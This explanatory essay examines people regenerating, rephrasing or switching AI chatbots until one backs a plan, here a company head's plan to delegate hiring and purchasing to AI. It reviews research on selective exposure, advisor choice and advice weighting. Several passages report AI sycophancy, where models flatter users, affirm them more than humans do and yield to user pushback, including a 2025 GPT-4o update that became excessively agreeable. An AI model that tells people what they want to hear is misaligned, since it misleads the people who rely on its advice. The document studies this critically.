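# Confirmatory advice-seeking and regenerating AI answers until they agree

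## What is shopping for agreement, and why does AI make it a new question?

Shopping for agreement means repeating a request for advice, rewording it or taking it elsewhere until an answer supports a plan, and then relying on that answer. The practice is much older than computers. A client who dislikes one lawyer's opinion can pay for another. The Irish Times article *The truth about financial advice* applied the phrase to people who consult an adviser about a choice they have already half made, and summarised research in which people sought out advisers they expected to agree with them. Psychologists call the wider habit selective exposure, which means choosing information sources likely to support what one already believes or prefers. AI chatbots make shopping for agreement easy because a new answer takes seconds and nobody else has to know about the earlier one.

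Suppose the head of a company wants an AI system to make all of the company's hiring and purchasing decisions, and she asks a chatbot whether this is wise. The answer is no, because her managers would lose the knowledge they need to spot a bad purchase or an unfair rejection, and because taking the decisions back later would be slow and expensive. She clicks for a new answer and gets a milder no. The third answer is yes, provided the company tries the system for a few months first. She pastes only the third answer into her proposal to the board.

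She may do all this in good faith, believing that the third answer is the best argued, and that answer may even be right. But the board will read one recommendation in favour, with no way of knowing that the two earlier answers were against.

The company head is the principal, the person or organisation that asks for advice and makes the decision. The chatbot is the advisor, a role that a human consultant could also fill. It recommends for or against a plan but does not decide. The company head's proposal is a delegation plan, a plan to let an AI system make decisions that people used to make. The case therefore involves two AI systems, the chatbot that advises and the system that would do the hiring and buying, though both might run on the same underlying model.

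She got her yes by regeneration, which means having the same model answer the same question again. Model switching means asking a different AI model, such as a rival firm's chatbot. Rephrasing means changing the wording, the stated facts or the question itself before asking again. She might have dropped the word "all", for example, or asked how to introduce the system rather than whether to. A principal can mix these methods, and someone who has just had two refusals probably will.

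### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text, and the model uses the updated text to compute the next set of probabilities.

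Suppose the answer to the company head has got as far as "Handing over these decisions would be", and suppose (the numbers are made up) that the next word is "risky" with probability 60 per cent and "sensible" with probability 15 per cent, with thousands of other words sharing the rest. Most runs will not continue with "sensible", but when one does, the sentences after it will tend to give reasons in favour, because text that opens that way usually does. A single early draw can therefore change a whole page of advice. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sample that reasoning too, which adds more random choices but also more opportunity for their effects to cancel out. A developer can make the software always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but chatbots for the general public normally leave the randomness in.

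So the company head's three answers are three samples from one distribution of possible answers, not the views of three advisors, and the yes did not come from a more careful analysis of the problem.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, favours yes over no in a way that random draws alone do not. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Perez and colleagues described it in 2022 as a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards whatever they approve of. Sharma and colleagues, whose results *PARROT* (2025) summarises, analysed roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of selection by about 6 per cent. Optimising further for such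 preferences amplified this small effect. *PARROT* also describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who ran 10,404 queries on 11 models and found that in advice settings the models affirmed users far more than humans did. This finding bears more directly on the company head, who wanted advice rather than a fact.

A written rule against flattery does not reliably prevent it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, even though OpenAI's published specification discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI attributed the change to a reward signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

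Sycophancy is easy to measure in arithmetic because the correct answer is known. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats the 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and one that tells the user how fantastic they are shows sycophantic praise, which can occur whether or not the sum is right. There is no answer key for whether a company should hand over its hiring, so the paper's looser description of sycophantic agreement is more useful here. Under that description, a model is sycophantic when it echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise produce. To test for this, the company head would compare the answers she gets when her question reveals her hopes with those she gets when it hides them.

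### A second opinion, a better question, a model under pressure

Asking again is often sensible. One test of whether it has become shopping is whether the person would have kept asking if the first answer had been favourable. If the company head's first answer had been yes, she would presumably have pasted it into the proposal and stopped there. Statisticians call her approach optional stopping, which here means deciding when to stop collecting answers based on the answers received so far.

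An honest second opinion passes the test. Suppose she had decided in advance to consult three different models, read all three answers whatever the first one was, and reported all three to the board. Someone watching her screen would still see her put a question to one chatbot after another. The difference is in how she decides when to stop and what she does with the answers she doesn't like.

People do stop checking sooner when they like the answer, and psychologists knew this long before chatbots. Decision Science News describes an experiment by Ditto and Lopez, published in 1992, in which subjects put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Subjects hoping for green waited much longer to accept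 the result than those hoping against it.

*Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026) came closer to the company head's situation. In a laboratory in Bonn, 496 subjects each chose between two options without knowing which one would take 4 euros from another participant. Before choosing, they could draw balls from a computerised box, for free and for as long as they liked. Each ball was a weak clue, because the box held 60 white balls out of 100 if one option was harmless and 40 if the other was. For 250 of the subjects, one option also paid them an extra 1.25 euros, so they had a reason to hope it was harmless. The chance that it was harmless started at 35 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a white ball on the first draw raised that to about 45 per cent and a black ball lowered it to about 26, and the screen showed the updated figure after every draw.

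Subjects with money at stake were more likely than the 246 without to keep drawing after mostly bad news and to stop after mostly good news. The median number of draws was 6 with a stake and 5 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so counting draws alone would not have revealed the pattern. Nobody can rerun the company head's afternoon with a favourable first answer, but the experiment's comparison group shows how people search when they have no reason to prefer one result.

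Chen and Heese also found no evidence that the selfish motive left the other participants worse off. Their analysis suggests that subjects who kept drawing after bad news learned more, which offset the influence of the money. Looking for good news can therefore lead people to the truth. But the screen in the Bonn experiment kept a running total, so subjects hoping for a white ball could not discard the black ones they had already drawn, whereas the company head could and did discard unwelcome answers.

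Correcting a badly put question is harder to classify. Suppose her first question left out that a manager would approve every purchase above a certain sum, and when she adds this, the answer changes from no to yes. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy with Bayesian methods, points out that a changed prompt may contain valid evidence, in which case a changed answer may be a rational update. That seems right, and a principal who supplies a true and relevant fact has improved the question. But if she looked for omissions only because the answer was no, she stops looking once it is yes. The yes is better informed than the no was, but the question still leaves out facts that would count against the plan, such as that the vendor has never run its system in a company this large. Checking whether each added fact is true would not reveal this, but asking whether she would have revised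 the question after a yes might.

She could also have stayed in the same conversation and told the chatbot that it was wrong. Models often give way when users do this. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies in which a model chooses an answer and a simulated user then pushes back. The models frequently adopted false suggestions, and the errors compounded over further turns. The paper disagrees with researchers who count every such reversal as sycophancy, and relates a model's conformity to how uncertain the model was.

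Whichever account is correct, giving way is a fact about the model and shopping is something the principal does. Either can occur without the other. A user who voices a passing doubt and gets a complete reversal has not shopped for anything. A user who presses the regenerate button exerts no pressure at all, and even a model with no sycophancy whatever could produce an occasional yes by the luck of the draw. So a cure for sycophancy, welcome as it would be, would not put an end to shopping for agreement. (A sufficiently sycophantic model, on the other hand, would make shopping unnecessary, as the first answer would already be yes.)

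The test has limits. A principal who knows her business well may have good reason to find a no surprising, and surprising results deserve a second look, so checking a no more carefully than a yes is not in itself a fault. Dropping the no from the record afterwards is harder to excuse. The test also depends on what someone would have done, which outsiders can rarely establish and the principal herself may get wrong.

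### Why it matters when the plan is delegation

If someone shops for agreement about a new kitchen and the kitchen turns out to be a mistake, they find out and still make the next decision. A plan to delegate decisions is different because it changes who makes the later ones, possibly including the decision to undo the plan.

Delegation is not bad in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, rules and authority they have handed over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how everyday use of language models can disempower people, also holds that deferring to an AI is not inherently a problem. It becomes one if, for example, it distorts a person's perception of reality. A board that sees one yes and none of the nos risks such a distortion.

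The larger worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over work and decisions, without any sudden seizure of control. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. For example, a state has much less reason to keep its citizens represented if its taxes come from AI profits instead of their labour. The state could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise against the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become global and permanent, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it.

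No single delegation plan comes close to causing permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves that term for cases where people lose their influence over consequential decisions and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it, so temporary delegation does not qualify. But it also notes that each transfer of decisions could be reasonable on its own while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The company head is one of many, and her competitors may be drafting similar proposals.

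A more hopeful view is that AI advisors could prevent accidental loss of control. Hardly anyone wants to lose control of their company or country by accident, so an intent-aligned advisor, one that tries to do what its principal wants, would warn its principal when a delegation plan threatened to bring that about, and the principal would choose something else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of the argument, relies on this view. It contends that if developers solve alignment, the few people who run the leading states and AI companies could have truthful assistants to tell them that they are heading for catastrophe. Presumably these leaders could get truthful AI if they wanted it, "and they will want it". The notes add that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome and that refusing might be a grave mistake. On this view, an advisor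 that always answered no would be useless too, because it has to tell the harmful plans from the good ones.

The hope depends heavily on that desire. In making the strongest case for the position they criticise, the notes themselves describe a hypothetical world of imperfectly aligned AI in which most people use systems that play down the danger. Truthful systems are still on sale there, but most people ignore the warnings, which amounts to model switching by an entire market.

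The company head's case raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale and without a market. Suppose her chatbot was intent-aligned and its first answer was a sound warning. Then the advisor did everything we hoped it would, and she still got her yes two clicks later. A better advisor might have answered no every time, or a principal with more to lose might not have clicked. Is the hope still justified if the principal can discard the warning and ask again?

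## Do people choose advisors who agree with them?

The company head who heard two refusals before she got a yes might have avoided them by asking someone else first, such as a consultant known to like automation. Most laboratory studies of advice don't let people choose their advisor, because the experimenter supplies the advice and then measures what people do with it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covered 143 studies and found that behavioural researchers had concentrated on how people use advice, while how people ask for it had been studied mostly by researchers on organisations.

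*Motivated Advice Seeking* (2025), by Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer of the University of Pennsylvania, reports five studies that combine requests for advice posted on Reddit with controlled experiments. The decisions included whether to quit a job and how to cover medical bills, according to The Irish Times. In one experiment, participants were 43 per cent more likely to seek advice from someone they expected to recommend the option they already preferred, according to TEBI's *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), a summary for investors and their advisers. People describing their own dilemmas also gave an average of 0.32 more reasons for their preferred option than for the alternatives, so the way they asked for advice favoured that option too.

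If participants were choosing between two advisors and picked the agreeable one 43 per cent more often than the other, about 59 in 100 chose the agreeable one. That would be a clear preference, but about 41 in 100 would still have chosen the advisor they expected to disagree. TEBI gives neither the underlying percentages nor the number of participants, and Gordon's CV listed the paper as under review in 2025, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

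The direction does fit an older literature on selective exposure. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled experiments in which people chose between information that supported their view and information that challenged it. On average, people preferred supporting information by about 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The preference was weaker when the belief had little to do with a person's values and when the person was already confident in it. It reversed when the challenging information would help with something the person was trying to do. Whether that exception applies to the company head depends on her goal, since a warning helps her run the company well but doesn't help her get her proposal past the board.

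Seeking out agreement is also different from avoiding disagreement, since someone who reads a newspaper she agrees with may also read one she doesn't. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, describe the evidence for seeking as moderate and the evidence for avoiding as poor, and add that it is less persuasive when the tasks are more realistic.

Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), in *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place*, gave 61 participants a client's decision problem and watched what information they looked for. Those who only had to make a recommendation searched in a more balanced way than people who were deciding for themselves. So a consultant with no plan of her own to protect may well look at evidence that the company head would skip, though she is less likely to if the company head picked her because she already favoured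 the plan.

### Dots and dates

In real decisions it is hard to tell why someone picks an agreeable advisor. She may want reassurance, or she may be looking for the best advisor. If she prefers an option, she presumably thinks it is the better one, and will therefore think that anyone who favours it has good judgement. Jaquiery and Yeung avoided this problem by asking questions on which hardly anyone has a preference and by using computer programs as advisors, so they could set how accurate each advisor was and how often it agreed with participants. They ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 participants.

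In the dots task, two boxes of dots appeared for 0.3 seconds and participants said which held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71 per cent of the time. After answering, they saw an advisor's answer and could revise their own. Each participant did 60 rounds with one advisor and 60 with another, followed by more rounds in which they chose which of the two to hear from. Participants in this task were never told the correct answers.

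The dates task asked whether a twentieth-century event, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year. It was shorter, with 15 questions for each advisor and then 10 where participants chose their advisor. It was also harder, and people got only 59 per cent right. Some participants saw the correct answer after each question while getting to know the advisors, and others did not. To compare an agreeing advisor directly with an accurate one, the researchers had people mark the year on a timeline. On average, the accurate advisor's marks fell about 4 years from the true date, while the agreeing advisor's fell about 4 years from the participant's own guess and about 16 from the true date.

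The table shows the average share of choices that went to the advisor named first in each row. An asterisk marks a share that was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

| Choice between advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
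| Agreeing or accurate | 46%* | 51%* | 17% |

Without feedback, people tended to choose the advisor who agreed with them more. In the dots task this did little harm to their accuracy, because the two advisors were equally accurate. In the dates task the less agreeing advisor was slightly more accurate, and during the learning phase that advisor's help raised participants' scores by 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the more agreeing one. Participants without feedback still chose the more agreeing advisor 63 per cent of the time.

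With feedback, people chose the accurate advisor over the agreeing one 83 per cent of the time, by far the strongest preference in the nine experiments. The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement itself is weaker. That preference was 63 per cent without feedback and 52 per cent with it, and a gap that size between two groups of fewer than 40 people could easily be chance.

Jaquiery and Yeung had expected participants to choose the agreeing advisor more often than the accurate one when there was no feedback, but participants did not. Some chose the agreeing advisor every time, others always chose the accurate one, and the rest fell everywhere in between, so the averages of 46 and 51 per cent do not mean that participants were indifferent. Two strong and opposite preferences may have cancelled out, or some people may have settled on an advisor for no particular reason.

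These results are somewhat encouraging for the hope that leaders would choose truthful AI if they could get it. People who could see which advisor was right chose that advisor. But in the dates task a gold star marked the correct answer, and nothing like that happens when a consultant or a chatbot gives an opinion on a delegation plan. The company head is much closer to the participants who got no feedback. She may learn in three years that the plan went badly, but even then she will not know what would have happened without it.

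### Shared politics and imaginary shapes

Feedback helped less in an experiment where people also knew the advisors' politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", a made-up category that followed no rule. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four supposed participants, which were really programs. Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. Within each pair, one source was right on 80 per cent of the shapes and the other on 50 per cent, no better than chance. After every shape, participants saw whether the source had been right.

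They then sorted 120 new shapes. For each shape, the software offered two of the four sources and the participant picked whose answer to see, believing that better performance would earn a larger bonus. If participants had no preference, each source would have received 25 per cent of the choices. In the first experiment, with 97 participants, the accurate source with similar politics received 33 per cent and the coin-flipper with similar politics 30 per cent. The accurate source with different politics received 24 per cent, and the coin-flipper with different politics 13 per cent. So people consulted the like-minded coin-flipper somewhat more often than the source with different politics that was right four times out of five. In a repeat with 101 new participants, the figures were 33, 27, 23 and 18 per cent, in the same order. Participants again preferred sources with similar politics, but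 the gap between 27 and 23 per cent could be due to chance.

These participants seem to have wanted an accurate advisor, at least in part, but shared politics led them to misjudge who was accurate. In both experiments, they rated the like-minded source who answered at random as better at the shape task than the accurate source with different politics (69 against 63 on a 100-point scale, then 67 against 62). This misjudgement statistically accounted for part of the effect of politics on whom they consulted.

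Feedback helped a lot with the dates but little here, probably because participants had to keep track of four sources instead of two, with only 20 shapes to judge each one by and political questions mixed in. Marks and colleagues let people continue only if they could say which sources were more similar to them, which excluded 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. People did not have to show that they had noticed which sources were accurate. The final samples therefore consisted of people who had paid attention to the politics, and the effect may be smaller among everyone else.

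The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets and watched others do the same. They gave others a good deal of credit for correct judgements they agreed with, but barely any for correct judgements they had disagreed with. If that is common, showing people that an advisor was right is not enough, because they also have to give credit to an advisor who contradicted them.

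### Why agreement can be a good sign

Choosing an advisor who agrees with you is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the company head answers 100 yes-or-no questions about her business and gets 70 right, but doesn't know which 70. One advisor gets 80 per cent right and another 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent of hers.

The better advisor agrees with her when both are right, on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the questions, and when both are wrong, on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent, for a total of 62 per cent. The weaker advisor agrees with her on 42 + 12 = 54 per cent. She can therefore identify the better advisor by counting agreements, without learning any of the correct answers. Agreement is a sign of accuracy here because good judges tend to agree on the correct answer but make their mistakes independently.

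More generally, if the principal is right with probability *p* and the advisor with probability *a*, they agree with probability (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*. When *p* is 0.7, every 10-point increase in the advisor's accuracy adds 4 points of agreement. When *p* is 0.59, as in the dates task, it adds fewer than 2. The two dates advisors who differed in accuracy (80 and 59 per cent) would therefore differ by only about half an agreement in 15 questions, and people without feedback unsurprisingly failed to tell them apart. In the dots task, the expected difference was about five agreements in 60, and people did lean towards the more accurate advisor.

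The formula also shows when this defence fails. If the principal does no better than chance, *p* is 0.5 and agreement carries no information. Below 0.5 the relationship reverses, and the best advisor is the one who contradicts her most. A successful executive may well be right on 70 per cent of the questions she meets every week, but there is much less reason to assume she is as accurate about handing a whole class of decisions to a system that nobody in the company has used before.

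Even when agreement does identify the better advisor, the benefit comes from the disagreements. The 80 per cent advisor disagrees with the company head on 38 questions in 100, and the advisor is right on 24 of those and she is right on 14. If she defers to the advisor on all 38, her score rises from 70 to 80. If she ignores the disagreements, her score stays at 70. The 60 per cent advisor disagrees with her on 46 questions and is right on only 18 of them, so in that case she should keep her own answer. A record of agreement can therefore be a sensible reason to pick an advisor, but it is no reason to dismiss that advisor's later disagreements.

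All of this depends on the advisor's mistakes being independent of the principal's, as Jaquiery and Yeung also point out. Suppose a third advisor trained at the same firm as the company head and absorbed the same mistaken ideas. He is right on 55 of the 70 questions she gets right and on only 5 of the 30 she gets wrong, repeating her error on the other 25. His accuracy is 60 per cent, but he agrees with her 80 times in 100. If she judged advisors by how often they agreed with her, she would rank him well above the advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time.

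### When a friendly source is the better one

Another defence applies even to an openly biased source. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) worked out when a Bayesian (someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires) should consult a source biased towards what she already believes. They then tested 201 people on the same problem.

The participant has to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds, say, 8 blue balls and 2 red ones. They may first consult either a Blue Expert or a Red Expert, but not both. An informed expert tells the truth. An uninformed Blue Expert always says "blue", and an uninformed Red Expert always says "red". Suppose half of the experts of each kind are informed.

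With no advice, the participant should guess blue and will be right 80 per cent of the time. The Blue Expert can mislead her only when the ball is red and the expert is uninformed, which happens 10 per cent of the time, so she will be right 90 per cent of the time if she follows this expert. The Red Expert says "red" whenever the ball is red (20 per cent) and whenever it is blue and the expert is uninformed (40 per cent). When the Red Expert says "red", the ball is therefore still twice as likely to be blue. She should guess blue whatever this contrarian expert says, and she will still be right only 80 per cent of the time.

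The Blue Expert is useful because the answer might be "red", which only an informed Blue Expert would ever say. Similarly, if a consultant who makes a living from automation tells the company head not to automate, that advice is very strong evidence against automating.

Montanari and Nunnari turn this into a rule. Let π be the prior probability of blue, which is above one half. Let λ_B be the chance that the Blue Expert says "blue" when the ball is red, and λ_R the chance that the Red Expert says "red" when the ball is blue. The contrarian Red Expert is the better choice only if

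λ_R < ((1 − π) / π) × λ_B.

With 8 blue balls in 10, the fraction is one quarter, so the contrarian is worth consulting only if its error rate is less than a quarter of the friendly source's. With 6 blue balls in 10, the fraction rises to two thirds, so a moderately more reliable contrarian is the better choice.

Participants followed only part of this rule. When the experts were equally reliable, the friendly expert was always the best choice, and participants consulted it in 66 per cent of decisions with 6 blue balls and 70 per cent with 8. In other versions, the Red Expert was uninformed 30 per cent of the time and the Blue Expert 70 per cent. The Red Expert was then the right choice with 6 blue balls and the wrong choice with 8, but participants consulted the Blue Expert in 24 per cent of decisions in both cases. They mostly chose the more reliable expert, regardless of how likely blue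 was to begin with. With 8 blue balls, about three quarters of their choices therefore went to a contrarian whose advice they should have ignored.

The clearest mistake in this experiment was consulting the contrarian too often. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply like agreement, and it fits better with the dates task, where people favored accuracy once they could see it. But nobody in the urn experiment had any reason to want the ball to be blue, whereas the company head wants her plan to go ahead.

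Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, ran a closely related experiment, which Montanari and Nunnari describe. It also included sources that were biased by omission, meaning they might fail to send a signal. With these sources the advice reverses, and it is better to consult the one biased against one's prior. For example, a friendly consultant might never lie about the vendor but also never mention its failures. His silence leaves the company head's view unchanged, whereas a hostile consultant would have told her about any failures. Participants often chose badly, and Charness and colleagues' explanation is that "it is difficult to correctly reason through information valuation problems". Whether a friendly source is better depends on whether it misleads by saying false things or by leaving things out, and few people seeking advice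 will know which kind they have.

The defence of choosing a friendly source depends on three other conditions. The principal must have some idea of how reliable each source is. Her prior must also have some basis. The participants could rely on the 8 blue balls because the experimenters had told them what was in the urn, but the company head's confidence in her plan may come only from enthusiasm. Finally, she must act on an unwelcome answer, because that is the only answer that makes a friendly advisor worth choosing. In the experiment, a "red" from the Blue Expert proved that the ball was red, but participants followed it only 83 per cent of the time.

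The rule is also meant for someone who can consult only one source. People with a limited budget for consultants are often in that position, but people with a chatbot rarely are, because they can ask for the case against their plan as easily as the case for it.

### Advisors who know what the principal wants to hear

The Blue Expert favours blue whatever the participant believes. Many advisors are more adaptable, and both defences fail when an advisor tailors the answer to the person asking.

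Jaquiery and Yeung built an advisor of this kind for the dots experiment that set agreement against accuracy. It agreed with participants 80 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. If the company head, who is right 70 per cent of the time, had such an advisor, it would be right on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the questions, slightly more than the honest 60 per cent advisor. But she would learn nothing from its answers about whether she is right. The chance that she is right stays at 70 per cent after a yes or a no, because the advisor is equally likely to agree with her when she is right and when she is wrong. A yes from the honest 60 per cent advisor raises that chance to about 78 per cent, and a no lowers it to about 61.

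So checking an advisor's accuracy is not enough to catch the problem. An advisor who repeats the principal's opinion is exactly as accurate as she is, and will look impressive if she is good at her job. In the dots experiment, participants' answers improved by about 5 percentage points with the accurate advisor and got about 1 point worse with the adaptable one. Without feedback, they still chose the adaptable advisor 46 per cent of the time.

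Human advisors also adapt to the person asking. According to TEBI's summary of Gordon and Schweitzer's research, advisors correctly identified the option the other person hoped to hear 63 per cent of the time, and recommended that option 70 per cent of the time. The researchers, quoted in the Irish Times, describe such advice as "co-created by both motivated advisees and motivated advisers". Adaptation can't explain all of these recommendations, though. If both figures come from the same advisors, at least 7 per cent of them recommended the preferred option without having identified it as preferred. They may have done so because people's preferred options are presumably often the better ones, or because the seekers had given more reasons for them.

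When the principal asks a chatbot for advice, her question usually reveals what she is hoping to hear, and if the system remembers earlier conversations, it may have months of her opinions to draw on. Language models also tend to affirm users in advice settings more than people do, so a long record of agreement is very weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose the company head trusts her chatbot because it has backed her last ten decisions. She would learn more by looking up what it told her at the time about the two or three that turned out badly. If it backed those as readily as the others, its agreement never helped her tell good decisions from bad ones.

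## What do people do with advice that disagrees?

The company head could have kept her chatbot's "no" and changed her mind a little. Psychologists have found that when advice disagrees with people's opinions, they move on average between a fifth and two fifths of the way towards it, which is often less than they should to be right.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used the standard method, the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is the principal. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then went through the questions again. This time the screen showed each participant's first estimate next to another student's, picked at random from a pool of 50, and the participant gave a final estimate. Final estimates with better than average accuracy earned a small bonus, which gave participants a reason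 to use the advice well. Participants never saw the correct dates.

These three numbers give the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from an initial estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a participant first guesses that the canal opened in 1905, the advisor estimates 1830, and the participant settles on 1885. The weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and 0.5 means she averaged the two estimates.

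The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. They had little reason to favour their own estimates, because the advisors were students like them and about as accurate, with average errors of 50 years against the participants' 56. Averaging the two estimates in the Suez example gives 1867 or 1868, close to the canal's actual opening in 1869. Averaging rarely gets this close, but two people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel.

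Giving advice too little weight is known as egocentric discounting. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people can tell good advice from poor but still discount both, even when they see the correct answer after each question. Average weights of 0.2 to 0.3 are common in such experiments, according to a conference poster by Himmelstein and Budescu (2022).

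*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports the meta-analysis's overall average as 39 per cent.

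The same resistance seems to occur outside the laboratory. Yaniv cites a 1989 review of genetic counselling, which found that people's intentions before counselling were the best predictor of what they decided about having children. This is weaker evidence, since some of those intentions may have been sensible.

### What the average hides

An average weight of 0.27 could mean that everyone moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that people ignore roughly three quarters of the advice they get and fully adopt the rest. In Yaniv's experiment, 58 per cent of the individual weights were about 0.3 or lower and 22 per cent were about 0.7 or higher, so both were probably happening.

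Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Overall, people most often compromised between their own judgement and the advice, and rarely adopted the advice completely. In some studies, however, they declined it more often than they compromised. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021) found more all-or-nothing responses among 24 people doing the dots task, but the task allowed only two answers, which may encourage such responses.

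Personality seems to affect whether people revise their opinions after advice more than how much they revise them. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, had 191 students estimate 100 airline distances between European capitals. Students who described themselves as independent and self-reliant rated their own competence more highly and left their estimates unchanged more often, but when they did revise, they changed them about as much as other students did. Across three studies, such people's initial estimates were somewhat more accurate, so some of their reluctance was justified. The company head is presumably quite independent and self-reliant too, and she may be right to trust herself on most days.

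### Advice from far away

Yaniv expected people to give less weight to advice the further it was from their own opinion. In his second experiment, with 48 participants, the computer chose near, intermediate or far advice, which differed from each person's first estimate by an average of 24, 50 and 94 years respectively. The more knowledgeable half of the participants gave the three kinds of advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave them 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear pattern. When Yaniv used advice at fixed distances in a third experiment, the weight fell with distance in both halves.

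Distant advice can move people further even when they give it less weight, because the weight is a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Multiplying the knowledgeable half's weights by the average distances gives a shift of roughly 8 years for near advice and 16 for far advice.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, later varied the distance more finely, because three broad categories could hide detail. In six experiments, people gave little weight to advice that was very far from or very near their own estimate, and the most weight to advice in between. When advice was near their estimate, they often saw no reason to change it, but the advice made them more confident that they had been right. Advice may therefore have had an effect even when its measured weight was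 zero.

Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, also found that students estimating the calories in various dishes gave distant advice more weight than close advice. In the first of three experiments, the weight was 0.05 for advice about 31 calories from the student's own estimate and 0.17 for advice about 242 calories away. This result depends on removing outliers, and in two of the three experiments the direction reverses if every answer is included. The outliers arise because the weight is the change in someone's estimate divided by the distance to the advice. If the advice is only 5 calories away and someone moves by 20, the weight is 4, and a few answers like that can distort an average. The low weight on close advice is therefore less certain than the general tendency to discount advice.

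These results apply only loosely to the company head, because a recommendation for or against a plan isn't a number. Still, they suggest that a flat no could shift her opinion more than the milder no she got on her second try, even if she gave it less weight.

### Disagreement also costs the advisor trust

When people hear from the same advisor repeatedly, disagreement can also reduce the weight they give that advisor later. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) with 46 people, again using dots. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

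Pescetelli and Yeung used four computerised advisors. Two were right about 80 per cent of the time and two about 60 per cent. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant's first answer about 80 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent. The researchers controlled accuracy and agreement separately by making each advisor's chance of agreeing depend on whether the participant's first answer was right.

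The accurate advisor who often disagreed was very useful. Participants could expect to get seven of every ten answers right. This advisor agreed with 5.5 of those seven and only 0.5 of the three wrong answers, so participants were right 92 per cent of the time when it agreed and 38 per cent of the time when it disagreed. The inaccurate advisor who often agreed also agreed with 5.5 of the seven right answers, but with 2.5 of the three wrong ones. When it agreed, participants were right 69 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 70 per cent before asking.

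Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no sign of depending on accuracy. Agreeing advisors also had more influence on participants' final answers, but so, to a lesser extent, did accurate ones. With feedback, accuracy became the main influence on trust, yet participants still trusted agreeing advisors more than equally accurate ones who agreed less. It is unclear whether feedback weakened the effect of agreement, because the difference in that effect between the two groups could be due to chance.

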